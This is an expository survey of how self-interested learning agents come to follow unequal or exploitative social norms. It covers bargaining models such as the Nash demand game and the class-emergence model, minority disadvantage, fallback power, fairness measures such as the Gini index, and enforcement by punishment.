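# Fairness and Social Welfare Among Norm-Learning Agents, and How Self-Interest Produces Exploitative Norms

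## What norms are, when they exploit, and how fairness is measured

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow, such as queueing or tipping in a restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares norms to a grammar, since both can grow out of people's dealings with one another without anyone planning them. Computer programs that learn from experience also form norms when many of them share an environment, and computer scientists have studied this process since the 1990s.

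Many norms help everyone who follows them, but some leave one part of a group working for the benefit of another. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) argue that when agents consider only their own interests, the norms that emerge may exploit some of them. Philosophers and economists studied unequal norms in human societies decades earlier. The fields do not share a vocabulary, so the terms need some care.

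### Norms, conventions and sanctions

A convention is a norm that holds because following it is each agent's best reply to everyone else following it. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash, so nobody has to punish switching. A norm of restraint, such as limiting how many fish each person takes from a lake, needs further support because each person could gain by quietly taking more while the others comply. That support is often a sanction, meaning a positive or negative reaction to behaviour, such as a fine, a word of thanks or a refusal to deal with someone again.

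According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains obedience to social norms by two beliefs. People believe that enough others follow the rule, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may be willing to punish them if they don't. People can follow a convention because of the first belief alone, without any view about what anyone ought to do.

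Computer scientists differ on where to draw the line between norms and conventions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar rules, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or not, backed by visible sanctions. In its simulated cafés and shops, a forbidden move stays physically possible, but an agent that makes it loses reward and gets a red cross that everyone can see. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) treats "norm" and "convention" as interchangeable and leaves sanctions out of its model. A finding about "norms" may therefore concern only conventions, and may not apply to rules that agents obey for fear of punishment.

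### How reward turns into behaviour

A self-interested agent is one whose reward depends only on its own outcomes. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write the goal of such an agent i as maximising the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is the agent's own reward at time t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. No other agent's reward appears in the formula. "Self-interested" describes what the agent learns from and implies nothing about greed or malice.

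Reinforcement learning is the method that turns this reward into behaviour. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have paid well. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, used a simple version at a simulated crossroads. When two cars are about to collide, each can go or stop. If both go, each receives −6. If one goes while the other stops, the one that goes receives 5, and the one that stops receives zero or less, depending on how long it has waited. Each car keeps an estimate U of what an action is worth in that situation and updates it after every encounter:

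new U = (1 − α) × old U + α × reward, with α = 0.2

A car's estimate for going starts at zero. If the car goes and the other car yields, the estimate rises to 1. A second success raises it to 1.8, and a crash then cuts it to 0.24. The car usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it picks at random. The probability of a random pick falls from 37% after 20 such encounters to under 1% after 100. Cars also pass their estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction. Larger studies replace the stored estimates with a neural network, but the learning loop is the same.

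With equal traffic on both roads, the north-south cars learned to go and the east-west cars learned to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs. In the other 492 they learned the reverse. The cars on the two roads had no relevant differences, so chance in the early encounters decided which road would wait. Once set, the pattern was a convention in the strict sense, because a car on the waiting road that drove on alone would crash.

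Designers can change what an agent learns by adding a term F to the reward it gets from its environment:

r′ = r + F

Woodgate and colleagues use reward shaping to build a self-directed sanction, an extra reward or penalty that the agent applies to itself. Theirs depends on whether the worst-off agent's position has improved, following the maximin principle of making that position as good as possible. Li and colleagues also subtract a penalty from reward, but it comes from a public sanction for the agent's own conduct. Although the arithmetic is similar, an agent that avoids fines is still self-interested, while one whose reward rises when another agent does better is not.

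### Norms that designers write and norms that emerge

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which designers write and impose the rules, from an emergent one, in which rules form through repeated interaction. Hybrid systems start with written rules and let the agents develop them further. Emergent norms suit settings that change too fast for written rules, but they can be inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on the group's starting conditions and the feedback its members gave one another.

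A norm-learning agent is one that picks up norms from interaction. It may do so simply by learning which behaviour pays, as the cars do, or by inferring rules from what others do, or by keeping an explicit record of shared behaviour. The agents of Woodgate and colleagues keep such a record. They gather berries on a grid, store their habits as if-then rules, and compare them with the other agents' rules at every step. A rule enters the group's list of norms once 90% of agents share it, a threshold the researchers take from work by J. E. Kittock in 1995. Some such percentage is the usual test that a norm has emerged. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) argues for applying it to explicit rules as well, where agents hear of a norm and decide whether to adopt it. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems.)

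The test is convenient but rather blunt. In the groups of four that Woodgate and colleagues used, 90% means all four agents. The test also measures only whether agents behave alike, while the definition of a norm includes expectations. For example, one rule on their list is that an agent with no berries moves. An agent alone on the grid would have reason to do the same, so the rule is closer to a shared habit than a norm. Toothbrushing is a similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Most people do it every morning, but not because they expect others to.

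Crossing 90% also does not show that a norm will last. Entrenchment, the persistence of a norm after the accidents that produced it, needs a separate measure, either the number of deviations needed to dislodge the norm or the time it takes to dislodge it. At the crossroads, in runs where one road carried 30% more traffic, the cars took about 25,000 time steps to settle on a rule. When Mashayekhi and colleagues reversed the imbalance, the opposite rule took over in about 6,000. This measures resistance to a change in conditions. Shymanski and colleagues measure resistance to dissent by how large a committed minority must be to convert half the population and how long full conversion takes.

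### When a norm exploits

An exploitative norm gives some agents more and others less than a feasible alternative would, and the losers keep following it because deviating alone would leave them even worse off. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2002), in *Inequality and Indignation*, analyse a minimal game with this structure, in which two players each choose between two options. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

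| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the pair has settled on A. The column player gets 1 while the row player gets 2. If only the column player switched to B, it would get 0, so it stays with A. Alternating between the two matching cells would give each player an average of 1.5, but they can only make that change together.

Whether the column player gains or loses from the norm depends on what we compare it with. The player does better than with no coordination at all, but loses half a point per round compared with taking turns, and the row player gains that half point. The economist John Roemer defined capitalist exploitation with a similar comparison. In his sense, a group is exploited if it would do better by withdrawing with an equal per-head share of society's productive assets, while the rest would do worse by withdrawing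 with their share, and would also do worse if the group left with only what it owns. Roemer imagines the whole group leaving together. A group can meet this definition even though each member would lose by leaving alone, and this difference keeps an exploitative norm in place.

The definition describes a structure and does not by itself show that anyone is wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on exploitation notes that both parties can end up better off, and that most philosophers then locate the wrong in unfairness. People inside an unequal arrangement may not see it as unfair. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that hardly anyone would object if the payoffs were 100 and 99 instead of 2 and 1. The structure would be the same, so any judgement must also consider the relative size of the inequality.

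A norm can be inefficient without being exploitative. If four agents get 3 each under a norm when they could have got 6 each, everyone loses and nobody profits. Exploitative norms can also be perfectly efficient. The payoffs of 2 and 1 add up to 3, and no cell in the table has a higher total. At the crossroads with unequal traffic, the cars on the quieter road learned to stop, which kept the average delay lower than the opposite rule would have, but those cars did all the waiting.

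Rule by force differs from an exploitative norm because the losers comply only while a stronger party threatens them with harm. In the two-player game, by contrast, the column player would still get nothing by switching alone even if the row player promised never to retaliate. The distinction is less clear when group members punish deviation, since their sanctions also make deviating less attractive. This still counts as a norm if the pressure comes from the group as a whole, perhaps including the losers, and not from one party's power over the rest.

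### Measuring outcomes

Here Rᵢ is the outcome of agent i, n is the number of agents and μ is their average outcome. Four measures recur in the experimental literature.

- Social welfare is the sum of all outcomes: W = Σᵢ Rᵢ.
- Minimum experience is the outcome of the worst-off agent: M = minᵢ Rᵢ.
- The Gini index measures inequality: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n²μ).
- Survival time is how long a shared resource lasts: T = the largest t for which h(t) > C, where h(t) is the stock at time t and C is the level at which it collapses.

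The survival formula is the one used in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language-model agents sharing a resource. Woodgate and colleagues instead measure how long the agents survive and call this robustness. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) measures "sustainability", the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is higher when they leave something for later. It also reports equality as 1 − G, so a higher figure means more equality. Some studies add a cooperation level, which *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) defines as the fraction of agents that cooperate. This measures the agents' behavior rather than their welfare.

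An example with four agents shows why one measure is not enough. In one society, each agent ends with 6. In another, they end with 14, 8, 4 and 2, so the average is higher, at 7, but the outcome is less equal. The gaps between the six pairs of agents in the second society are 6, 10, 12, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 40. The Gini formula counts every pair twice, giving 80, and divides by 2 × 16 × 7 = 224, for a result of about 0.36, compared with 0 for the equal society.

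| Outcomes | Sum | Minimum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 14, 8, 4, 2 | 28 | 2 | 0.36 |

The unequal society is better off in total but worse on both measures of fairness, so evidence for one of these qualities is not evidence for the other. If the equal society was a feasible alternative, the two poorest agents have lost 6 between them while the two richest have gained 10. Whether a norm that produced this outcome counts as exploitative then depends on what would happen to a poor agent that broke it alone.

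The same split appears in real experiments. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Their most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, with a different reward, shared the apples and the work almost evenly and collected about 12% less. The researchers combine productivity and equality in one figure, Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that falls sharply when anyone is left with nothing. It was 70 for the productive group and 270 for the even one. In the four-agent example, their formula gives 6 for the equal society and about 5.7 for the other. Any combined score depends on a judgment about how much equality is worth, so readers who weigh equality differently will want the separate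 numbers.

Each measure has limitations. The Gini index is the same for four agents with 6 each and four with 1 each. Its maximum depends on group size, and with four agents it reaches only 0.75 even if one of them has everything. The index can also rise when outcomes improve. The most delayed cars at the crossroads all waited six time steps, and their index was practically zero. After Mashayekhi and colleagues made the cars more considerate, some of that group waited only five, and the index rose to 0.11. The minimum depends on a single agent. Outcomes of 22, 2, 2 and 2 have the same sum and minimum as 14, 8, 4 and 2, but a higher Gini index of 0.54.

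How fair an outcome looks also depends on the period over which payoffs are measured. Two players who alternate between payoffs of 2 and 1 have unequal payoffs in any single round but equal totals over two. Mohamed and colleagues therefore average each agent's return over many episodes, which distinguishes groups whose members take turns at a job that lowers their own return from groups in which the same agents always do it.

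### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical models can explain why a norm would form or last under stated assumptions, but they cannot show that those assumptions hold in practice. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge this limit, offering their simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms rather than to forecast any particular society. Laboratory experiments with people can test whether a predicted norm forms, though usually in short sessions with small stakes.

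Simulations with reinforcement learners can show that self-interest is enough to produce a given norm in a given environment, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. Researchers can also identify causes within that environment by changing only the agents' reward, or only the rules around them, and comparing the results. Woodgate and colleagues name the simplicity of their scenarios as the main threat to the validity of their results.

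Language-model agents pose a different problem. They are trained on text about human norms before the experiment starts, so a norm that seems to form among them may come from that training. Li and colleagues made their 50 rules arbitrary to guard against this. The best model they tested finished its task without breaking the hidden rule in 55.3% of trials. Only deployed systems show what happens outside the laboratory, but they seldom have a comparison group, and in some fields there has been little to observe. At the end of 2025, Darius and colleagues knew of no multi-agent system in use in welfare administration.

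## Bargaining models: how equal agents settle on unequal shares

At the simulated crossroads, one of the two cars had to wait, so every encounter had an unequal outcome. Two agents dividing a resource can always split it evenly, but economists have shown that agents with the same abilities and no prejudice can still settle on shares of 70% and 30% and keep to them for a very long time. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) presents a much-studied model of how this happens.

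### The game and the agents

The model uses the Nash demand game, which grew out of the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in the 1950s. Two agents each demand a share of a pie, which stands for any divisible property, without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100% or less, both agents get what they demanded; otherwise, both get nothing. Axtell and colleagues allow only three demands: 30%, 50% or 70%. In the table, the row agent's payoff comes first.

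| | Other demands 70 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 70** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **Demand 30** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Three combinations use up the whole pie: 70 and 30, 50 and 50, and 30 and 70. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its demand alone. Since the game does not determine which of the three will occur, the researchers simulated a population to find out.

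The program pairs agents at random, so that each plays about once per period. Every agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded and assumes that the next opponent will behave like them. If h is the share of remembered demands that were for 70, and l is the share that were for 30, the agent expects these payoffs:

- from demanding 30: 30
- from demanding 50: 50(1 − h)
- from demanding 70: 70l

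An agent usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, its best reply. With a small probability ε, the error rate, it picks one of the three demands at random. At ε = 0.2, it departs from its best reply in about 13% of encounters, because a third of the random picks are the best reply.

A population whose members all look alike can settle on equal sharing. If everyone remembers only demands for 50, then 50 is everyone's best reply, and each round adds more demands for 50 to their memories. In one run with 100 agents, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 0.2, the population reached equal sharing in 80 periods. It cannot settle on 70 and 30, because two agents who look alike have no way to tell which of them should demand 70 and which 30.

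The population can also get stuck in constant dispute, which Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state. Some agents demand 70 and others 30, and their demands often don't add up to 100. Two demands for 70 leave both agents with nothing, and two demands for 30 leave 40% of the pie unclaimed. The average agent gets about a quarter of the pie, half of what equal sharing would bring. No agent deliberately demands 50, because an agent that has never met a demand for 50 expects 50 and 70 to succeed equally often, only against opponents who demand 30, and 70 brings more. One such dispute lasted more than a billion periods. It did not produce classes, however, because individual agents kept switching between demanding 70 and demanding 30.

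### What a meaningless label changes

Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a visible label, dark or light, that did not affect its abilities or payoffs. Agents kept a separate memory for each label and replied to each opponent using the memory for that opponent's label. With 50 agents of each kind, a memory of 20 and an error rate of 0.2, four runs from different random starting points produced four different outcomes.

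In one run, all the agents were sharing equally after about 150 periods. In another, the two groups shared equally with each other, but the light agents were still in dispute among themselves. A third run took about 225 periods to reach equal sharing within each group and a 70–30 split between them, with every dark agent expecting light agents to give way and every light agent expecting dark agents to insist. The last run, which the researchers describe as a divided underclass under a united elite, had reached the same 70–30 split after 260 periods, but the light agents were fighting among themselves while the dark agents shared peacefully.

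The third run fits the definition of an exploitative norm. Equal sharing is feasible and would use up the same pie, so the dark agents' extra 20 comes from the light agents. If one light agent demands 50 from a dark agent while everyone else follows the norm, it gets 0 instead of 30. The model has no punishment, so best replies alone sustain the norm.

If agents meet both groups equally often and make no errors, dark agents average 60 per encounter and light agents 40. Compared with equal sharing, social welfare is the same, minimum experience falls from 50 to 40, and the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.1.

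### How many deviations it takes to break a norm

The payoff formulas also show how entrenched an unequal norm is. Take a dark agent whose last 20 light opponents all demanded 30. Suppose some light agents start to demand 50, and let x be the fraction of the dark agent's remembered demands that are for 50. Demanding 70 then has an expected payoff of 70(1 − x), while demanding 50 guarantees 50. The dark agent therefore switches to 50 once x exceeds 2/7, which takes six demands for 50 in a memory of 20.

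Demands for 70 upset equal sharing most easily. If x is the share of such demands in an agent's memory, asking for 50 brings 50(1 − x) on average and asking for 30 brings 30. The agent therefore switches to asking for 30 when x exceeds 40%, which takes at least nine demands in a memory of 20. The same calculation for the other deviations gives the following results.

| Settled norm | Whose memory | Unusual demand met | Number needed in 20 | New best reply |
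|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | Either group | 70 | 9 | 30 |
| Equal sharing | Either group | 30 | 15 | 70 |
| 70–30 split | High group | 50 | 6 | 50 |
| 70–30 split | High group | 70 | 12 | 30 |
| 70–30 split | Low group | 30 | 9 | 70 |
| 70–30 split | Low group | 50 | 13 | 50 |

The unequal norm therefore takes fewer deviations to break than the equal one, six rather than nine. But the shortest way out requires light agents to make demands that lose them 30 each time, and converting one dark agent is not enough. A light agent's best reply becomes 50 only once 13 of the last 20 dark agents it met have asked for 50, and meanwhile the first dark agent is forgetting the six unusual demands.

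The losers could end the norm quickly if they acted together. If every light agent demanded 50 from every dark one, the dark agents would find after about six meetings each that 50 was their best reply too. Each light agent would lose 180 from the refusals, but the extra 20 per meeting would make up the loss in nine more meetings. The agents in the model never do this, because each replies only to its own memory, and the best reply to that memory is to demand 30.

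### Why equality wins eventually, and why eventually may be too late

No norm in this model lasts forever, because enough random errors eventually coincide to tip the population into another state. In 1993, Young developed a method for finding which states such a process occupies in the very long run. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it stays above zero as the error rate shrinks towards zero. When errors are rare, a change that needs six of them happens far more often than one that needs nine, so the population leaves the unequal norm more readily than it leaves equal sharing. Axtell and colleagues state that equal sharing, both between and within groups, is the only stochastically stable outcome if memories are long enough and the population is large enough relative to memory length.

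That result describes what happens as time goes to infinity, and the wait can be very long. With an error rate of 0.2, a light agent demands 50 by mistake in about one of every 15 meetings with dark agents. The chance that at least six of a dark agent's last 20 light opponents made that mistake is about 1 in 665. If the agent remembers 40 opponents instead of 20, it needs 12 such demands to convert, and the chance drops to about 1 in 136,000. Doubling the memory makes conversion about 200 times rarer, and converting one agent is only the first step.

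In simulations, Axtell and colleagues found the same exponential growth in the time agents take to move from constant dispute to equal sharing. For ten agents with an error rate of 0.1, the wait averaged more than 100,000 periods at a memory of 13 and about a million at a memory of 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents. They note that people don't have a million interactions each, so a state that is temporary in theory can outlast the society.

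The researchers could not measure how long the 70–30 norm takes to break down. Even with ten agents of each kind, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 0.1, conditions under which dispute gave way after roughly a thousand periods, escapes from the norm were too rare to study. The claim that unequal norms persist for exponentially long times therefore rests on the structure of the model and on the measurements for dispute. This inference is reasonable, since even the small populations tested hardly ever left the norm.

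These waiting times depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that agents meet at random across the whole population. If they dealt mainly with neighbours, as people do, a few of them could switch to equal sharing locally, and Axtell and colleagues note that this can make the wait depend much less on population size. The second is that agents see only labels and demands, and have no concept of a ruling class. *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II* (Dessalles, Galam and Phan, 2006) gave agents an explicit representation of the dominant class once one had emerged. Class behaviour could then become stochastically stable, so equality was no longer necessarily favoured in the long run.

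### How often unequal norms form from an even start

Four runs show what can happen, but not how often. To investigate this, Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues rebuilt the program in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*. Their results for agents without labels matched the original. For labelled agents, an unequal norm never appeared with the original settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20. The researchers contacted Axtell to check that they had the right decision rule. Unequal norms emerged when they cut the population to 20, the memory to five and the error rate to 0.05, but equal sharing was still by far the most common result.

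The payoffs help explain this. An agent whose memory holds the three demands in equal numbers expects 30 from demanding 30, about 33 from demanding 50, and about 23 from demanding 70. A population with evenly mixed memories therefore starts out leaning towards the equal split. Short memories stray further from an even mix by chance, which makes an unequal outcome more likely. In their own example without labels, Axtell and colleagues started the agents near the point where all three demands have the same expected payoff. At that point, about 43% of remembered demands are for 30, 40% are for 70 and only 17% are for 50, so the agents do not start out leaning towards the equal split.

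Poza and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, under which agents reply only to the most frequent demand in memory. Unequal norms then emerged much more often, and the researchers easily found every pattern in the original paper. Under this rule, evenly mixed memories no longer favour 50. The equal norm also loses its greater resilience, because an agent with a memory of 20 changes its reply after 11 unusual demands under either norm. Whether equality or class is the normal result thus depends on a detail of how agents process their experience, and the original study gives no evidence about which rule real agents use. *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* (Poza, Santos and colleagues, 2011) later placed agents with the cruder rule on a grid where they met only neighbours. All the lasting patterns of the original reappeared, along with some new ones.

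A more basic challenge comes from the physicist Gérard Weisbuch. In the original model, agents observe their opponents' demands and work out what each reply would have earned. The agents of Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, know only their own profits, which makes them closer to the reinforcement learners at the crossroads. Each agent keeps a preference Jⱼ for every demand j. After an encounter, it shrinks all three preferences slightly and adds the profit π to the one it has just used:

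new Jⱼ = (1 − γ) × old Jⱼ + πⱼ

Here πⱼ is zero for the two demands the agent did not make. The agent then chooses demand j with probability proportional to exp(βJⱼ), so a large β makes it stick closely to the demands that have earned it the highest payoffs. Weisbuch mostly used γ = 0.05 and β = 2.

With these settings, agents form firm habits. Some of his populations settled on everybody demanding 50, some on everybody demanding 30, and others on a stable mixture of agents who demanded 70 and agents who demanded 30. He never saw the constant dispute in which individuals go back and forth, and suspects that the fixed error rate in the earlier model caused it. An agent that always demands 30 has a preference of 0.3/0.05 = 6 for that demand and almost none for the others. By his formula, it tries 50 only about once in 160,000 encounters, compared with once in 15 for the agents of Axtell and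 colleagues. Because it almost never makes a higher demand, it can't learn that one would succeed, so a whole population can go on leaving 40% of every pie unclaimed.

In Weisbuch's runs with two labelled groups of 100 agents, a 70–30 norm formed only when one group started with a strong preference for demanding 70, and once formed it was permanent. He concludes that learning can reinforce and stabilise discrimination but does not create it from unbiased beginnings. He suggests that wars and invasions could supply the initial bias, with the resulting inequality lasting long afterwards.

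Part of this disagreement comes from different ideas of an unbiased start. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, simulated two groups of equal size whose members could demand 4, 5 or 6 slices of a ten-slice pie. Nearly 60% of the runs ended in an equal split between the groups, and the rest divided evenly between norms favouring one group and norms favouring the other. Bruner drew the starting mix of strategies at random from all possible mixes, so neither group had an advantage on average, but in many runs one group began much more aggressive than the other. Weisbuch instead gave every agent its own random preferences around a neutral point, and in a group of 100 these differences largely cancel out.

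Both findings are compatible with small accidents growing into a norm, provided the accidents are large enough to affect the group as a whole. Chance alone can produce such an accident in a small population with short memories, as the runs with 20 agents show, but a large population with long memories needs some initial bias. Weisbuch's conclusion also depends on agents being able to demand 50. The cars at the crossroads had no such compromise, and they reached an unequal convention without an initial bias.

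Inequality can emerge between individuals even without labels to support a class norm. Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, placed 120 unlabelled reinforcement learners in a circle, gave them equal initial wealth, and had each bargain with its two neighbours over a pie made from their combined wealth. The agents learned to use about 98% of the resources, but most ended with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their initial wealth. Each agent had to make the same demand of both neighbours, and once those neighbours had learned to ask for a lot, its best option was to ask for little. After the first 1,000 of 3,000 rounds, wealth also affected the size of later pies, so early differences could carry forward.

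### Why a minority tends to settle for less

In Bruner's main result, when one group made up only 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with its members demanding 4 slices from majority members, who demanded 6. The reverse happened in fewer than 7% of runs. The two groups had the same abilities and preferences, and neither was prejudiced against the other.

The shares become unequal because the groups learn about each other at different speeds. In a population of 18 agents of one kind and two of the other, paired at random, a minority agent meets a majority agent in 18 out of 19 encounters, while a majority agent meets a minority agent in only 2 out of 19. To collect ten experiences of the other group, a minority agent needs about 11 encounters and a majority agent needs 95. The minority therefore adapts to the majority's early behaviour before the majority has learned much about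 the minority.

Minority agents adapt to a population that has not yet settled. If majority agents demand 4, 5 and 6 slices equally often, a minority agent that demands 4 always gets 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two times in three and brings 3.3 slices on average, while demanding 6 succeeds one time in three and brings an average of 2. Minority agents therefore learn to demand 4. Majority agents gradually learn that they can demand 6 from the minority, and by then each side's demand is the best response to the other's.

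The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had already described a similar effect between species. They showed in 2003 that when two species depend on each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the better terms, and they named this the Red King effect. In the cultural version, group size takes the place of evolutionary speed. The economist Thomas Schelling's example of two drivers racing towards each other shows why slowness can be an advantage. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other, who can still react, has to swerve.

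Bruner's groups changed by a standard rule for imitation, the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads within a group in proportion to its success:

new share = old share × (payoff of the strategy / average payoff in the group)

In *The cultural Red King effect*, O'Connor (2017) tested whether the result holds for agents like those of Axtell and colleagues, who respond to their own memories and don't imitate others. The result held and was stronger. With 20 agents, a memory of 10 and demands of 4.5, 5 or 5.5 slices, the larger group became more likely to get the larger share as its proportion of the population grew.

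Bruner also found that the effect disappears under the best-response dynamic, in which the same fraction of each group updates at every step and replies to the current behaviour of the whole population. Both groups then adjust equally fast. The effect persists among O'Connor's agents, who also choose best replies, because they learn only from the opponents they meet. It therefore depends on unequal experience, not on whether agents imitate or calculate. If all members of each group could observe the other group's record, the minority would not face this particular disadvantage.

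Interacting more within one's own group does not remove the minority's disadvantage either. In Bruner's simulations, minority members who met each other more often than chance would predict had higher average payoffs, since fewer of their encounters were on unfavorable terms. But the unequal norm remained just as likely. If the groups make up 20% and 80% of the population, minority members normally have 80% of their encounters with outsiders and majority members 20%. A moderate preference for one's own group might lower these figures to 64% and 16%, but the ratio would still be four to one. The disadvantage did depend on how accurately agents identified each other's group. For a minority of 25%, it persisted only when they were correct more than 95% of the time. Below that, equal splits became overwhelmingly likely.

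### When being in the minority is an advantage

The minority, which learns faster, loses only if its best early reply is a low demand. Suppose the low demand is L slices, the high demand is 10 − L, and the majority starts by making low, equal and high demands equally often. A low demand always yields L, while a high demand succeeds one time in three and yields (10 − L)/3 on average. These payoffs are equal at L = 2.5, so the minority should lean towards low demands when L is above 2.5 and high demands when L is below it. Consistent with this, the minority in O'Connor's simulations tended to lose when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5 slices and to win when it was 1 or 2. Its advantage in the latter cases was small because most of those runs ended in an equal split.

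The effect also reverses in games with no safe option, such as the two-option matching game that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit analyse. A minority agent does best by always picking its own favourite when the majority picks both options equally often. Bruner simulated such a game, in which two groups prefer different meeting places. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of runs.

O'Connor argues that several realistic features work against minorities. One is risk aversion, meaning that each additional slice is worth less to an agent than the one before. She represented it by giving x slices a value of 3 ln(x + 1). With L = 2, two certain slices are worth 3.3, while a one-in-three chance of eight slices is worth 2.2. Demanding two slices becomes the better early reply, and the minority's advantage turns into a disadvantage. People with little wealth tend to be more averse to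 risk, so a minority that is already poor would be especially exposed to this disadvantage.

Suspicion of strangers also favours the majority. O'Connor had some agents make a high demand the first time they met a member of the other group, changing nothing else about their behaviour. In a population that was 90% majority, with L = 3, increasing the proportion of such first demands raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%. Existing discrimination had a similar effect. When some agents entered a new setting already expecting the majority to get more, minority agents quickly adapted to that expectation. Slower learners might have held out until the majority learned to share.

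These results show that minority disadvantage can arise this way. Bruner says explicitly that he does not claim the mechanism explains most real cases, and experimenters have since tested it in the laboratory. The mechanism matters in practice because it suggests that removing prejudice might not be enough to end the disadvantage. Agents in these models treat the groups differently only because their experiences with them differ.

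Memory length, like group size, can make groups learn at different speeds. As O'Connor recounts, Young proved in 1993 that when two groups bargain and one has access to a longer record of past dealings, the group with the shorter record gets the smaller share in the long run. In the tipping calculation, a high group with a memory of 20 gives up its demand for 70 after six refusals, whereas one with a memory of 40 gives it up only after 12, so the group with the shorter memory concedes sooner. Edoardo Gallo later derived a similar result for groups whose members share information over networks. Agents with many connections see a larger sample of past demands, so a few unusual demands do not change their behavior.

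### What happens when one side has more to fall back on

So far, an agent that fails to reach agreement gets nothing. In practice, people often have something to fall back on, such as savings or another job offer. Economists call the value of this alternative the disagreement point, and they commonly use it as a measure of bargaining power. Nash argued that two rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises

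(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points. If both have nothing to fall back on, each gets 50. If one has a fallback of 20, the formula gives that bargainer 60 and the other 40.

Learning agents can arrive at a similar result without reasoning about power. Suppose that in the 30–50–70 game, dark agents get 20 whenever bargaining fails, while light agents still get nothing. A dark agent now loses 50 instead of 70 when its demand for 70 is refused. It therefore keeps demanding 70 until more than 40% of the light opponents it remembers have asked for 50, which means nine out of 20, compared with six when it had no fallback. Light agents still abandon equal sharing after meeting nine demands for 70. The equal norm and the norm favouring the dark group are now equally hard to break, and with any fallback above 20, the unequal norm is harder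 to break.

Nash's formula has the same turning point. With a fallback of 20, the equal split gives (50 − 20) × 50 = 1,500, and the 70–30 split gives (70 − 20) × 30 = 1,500. The match is expected because, according to LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) in *Power by Association*, Young proved that when two populations learn to play the demand game, the stochastically stable outcome is Nash's solution. So the hopeful conclusion that equality has the advantage in the very long run holds only if the groups have similar alternatives to a deal.

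A fallback also protects a group that has ended up with the smaller share. If dark agents were the ones demanding 30, one who alone demanded 50 would lose 10 instead of 30. Dark agents would start demanding 50 once seven of 20 opponents had asked for 50, whereas agents with no fallback need 13.

Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, applied the idea to academic research, where one partner may have a more secure position or less to lose if a joint project fails. In their models, the less powerful partner can end up at a disadvantage in bargaining. They assumed that every member of the powerful group had the same fallback, which is rarely true of real groups.

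LaCroix and O'Connor relaxed that assumption and found that even one powerful member makes it more likely that the whole group gets the larger share. The powerful agent can risk making high demands, and opponents who meet it learn to expect high demands from everyone with the same label. The same process can hurt powerful members of the other group, who get the smaller share despite their stronger position once a norm has formed against their label. LaCroix and O'Connor relate this to housework, which women still tend to do more of even when they earn as much as their husbands or more. A model of two individuals bargaining from equal positions would predict an even division, but the partners in a household have also learned what people expect of husbands and wives.

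## Enforcement models: why a norm that harms many can last

The unequal norms in the bargaining models last without punishment because an agent that demands more than its usual share gets nothing. Under other harmful norms, people gain by deviating. If custom requires poorer villagers to give part of their harvest to richer ones, a villager who stops has more to eat, so the custom will decay unless somebody reacts. Theorists have therefore studied when group members, including those who would be better off without the norm, will punish deviation.

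### Punishing those who do not punish

Punishing someone usually burdens the punisher, for example by taking time or risking retaliation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers therefore provide a public good, and that second-order free riders, who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others, can exploit them. If these free riders do better than the punishers, punishment dies out, and so does the norm. Punishing the free riders raises the same problem again, since whoever punishes them also takes on a burden.

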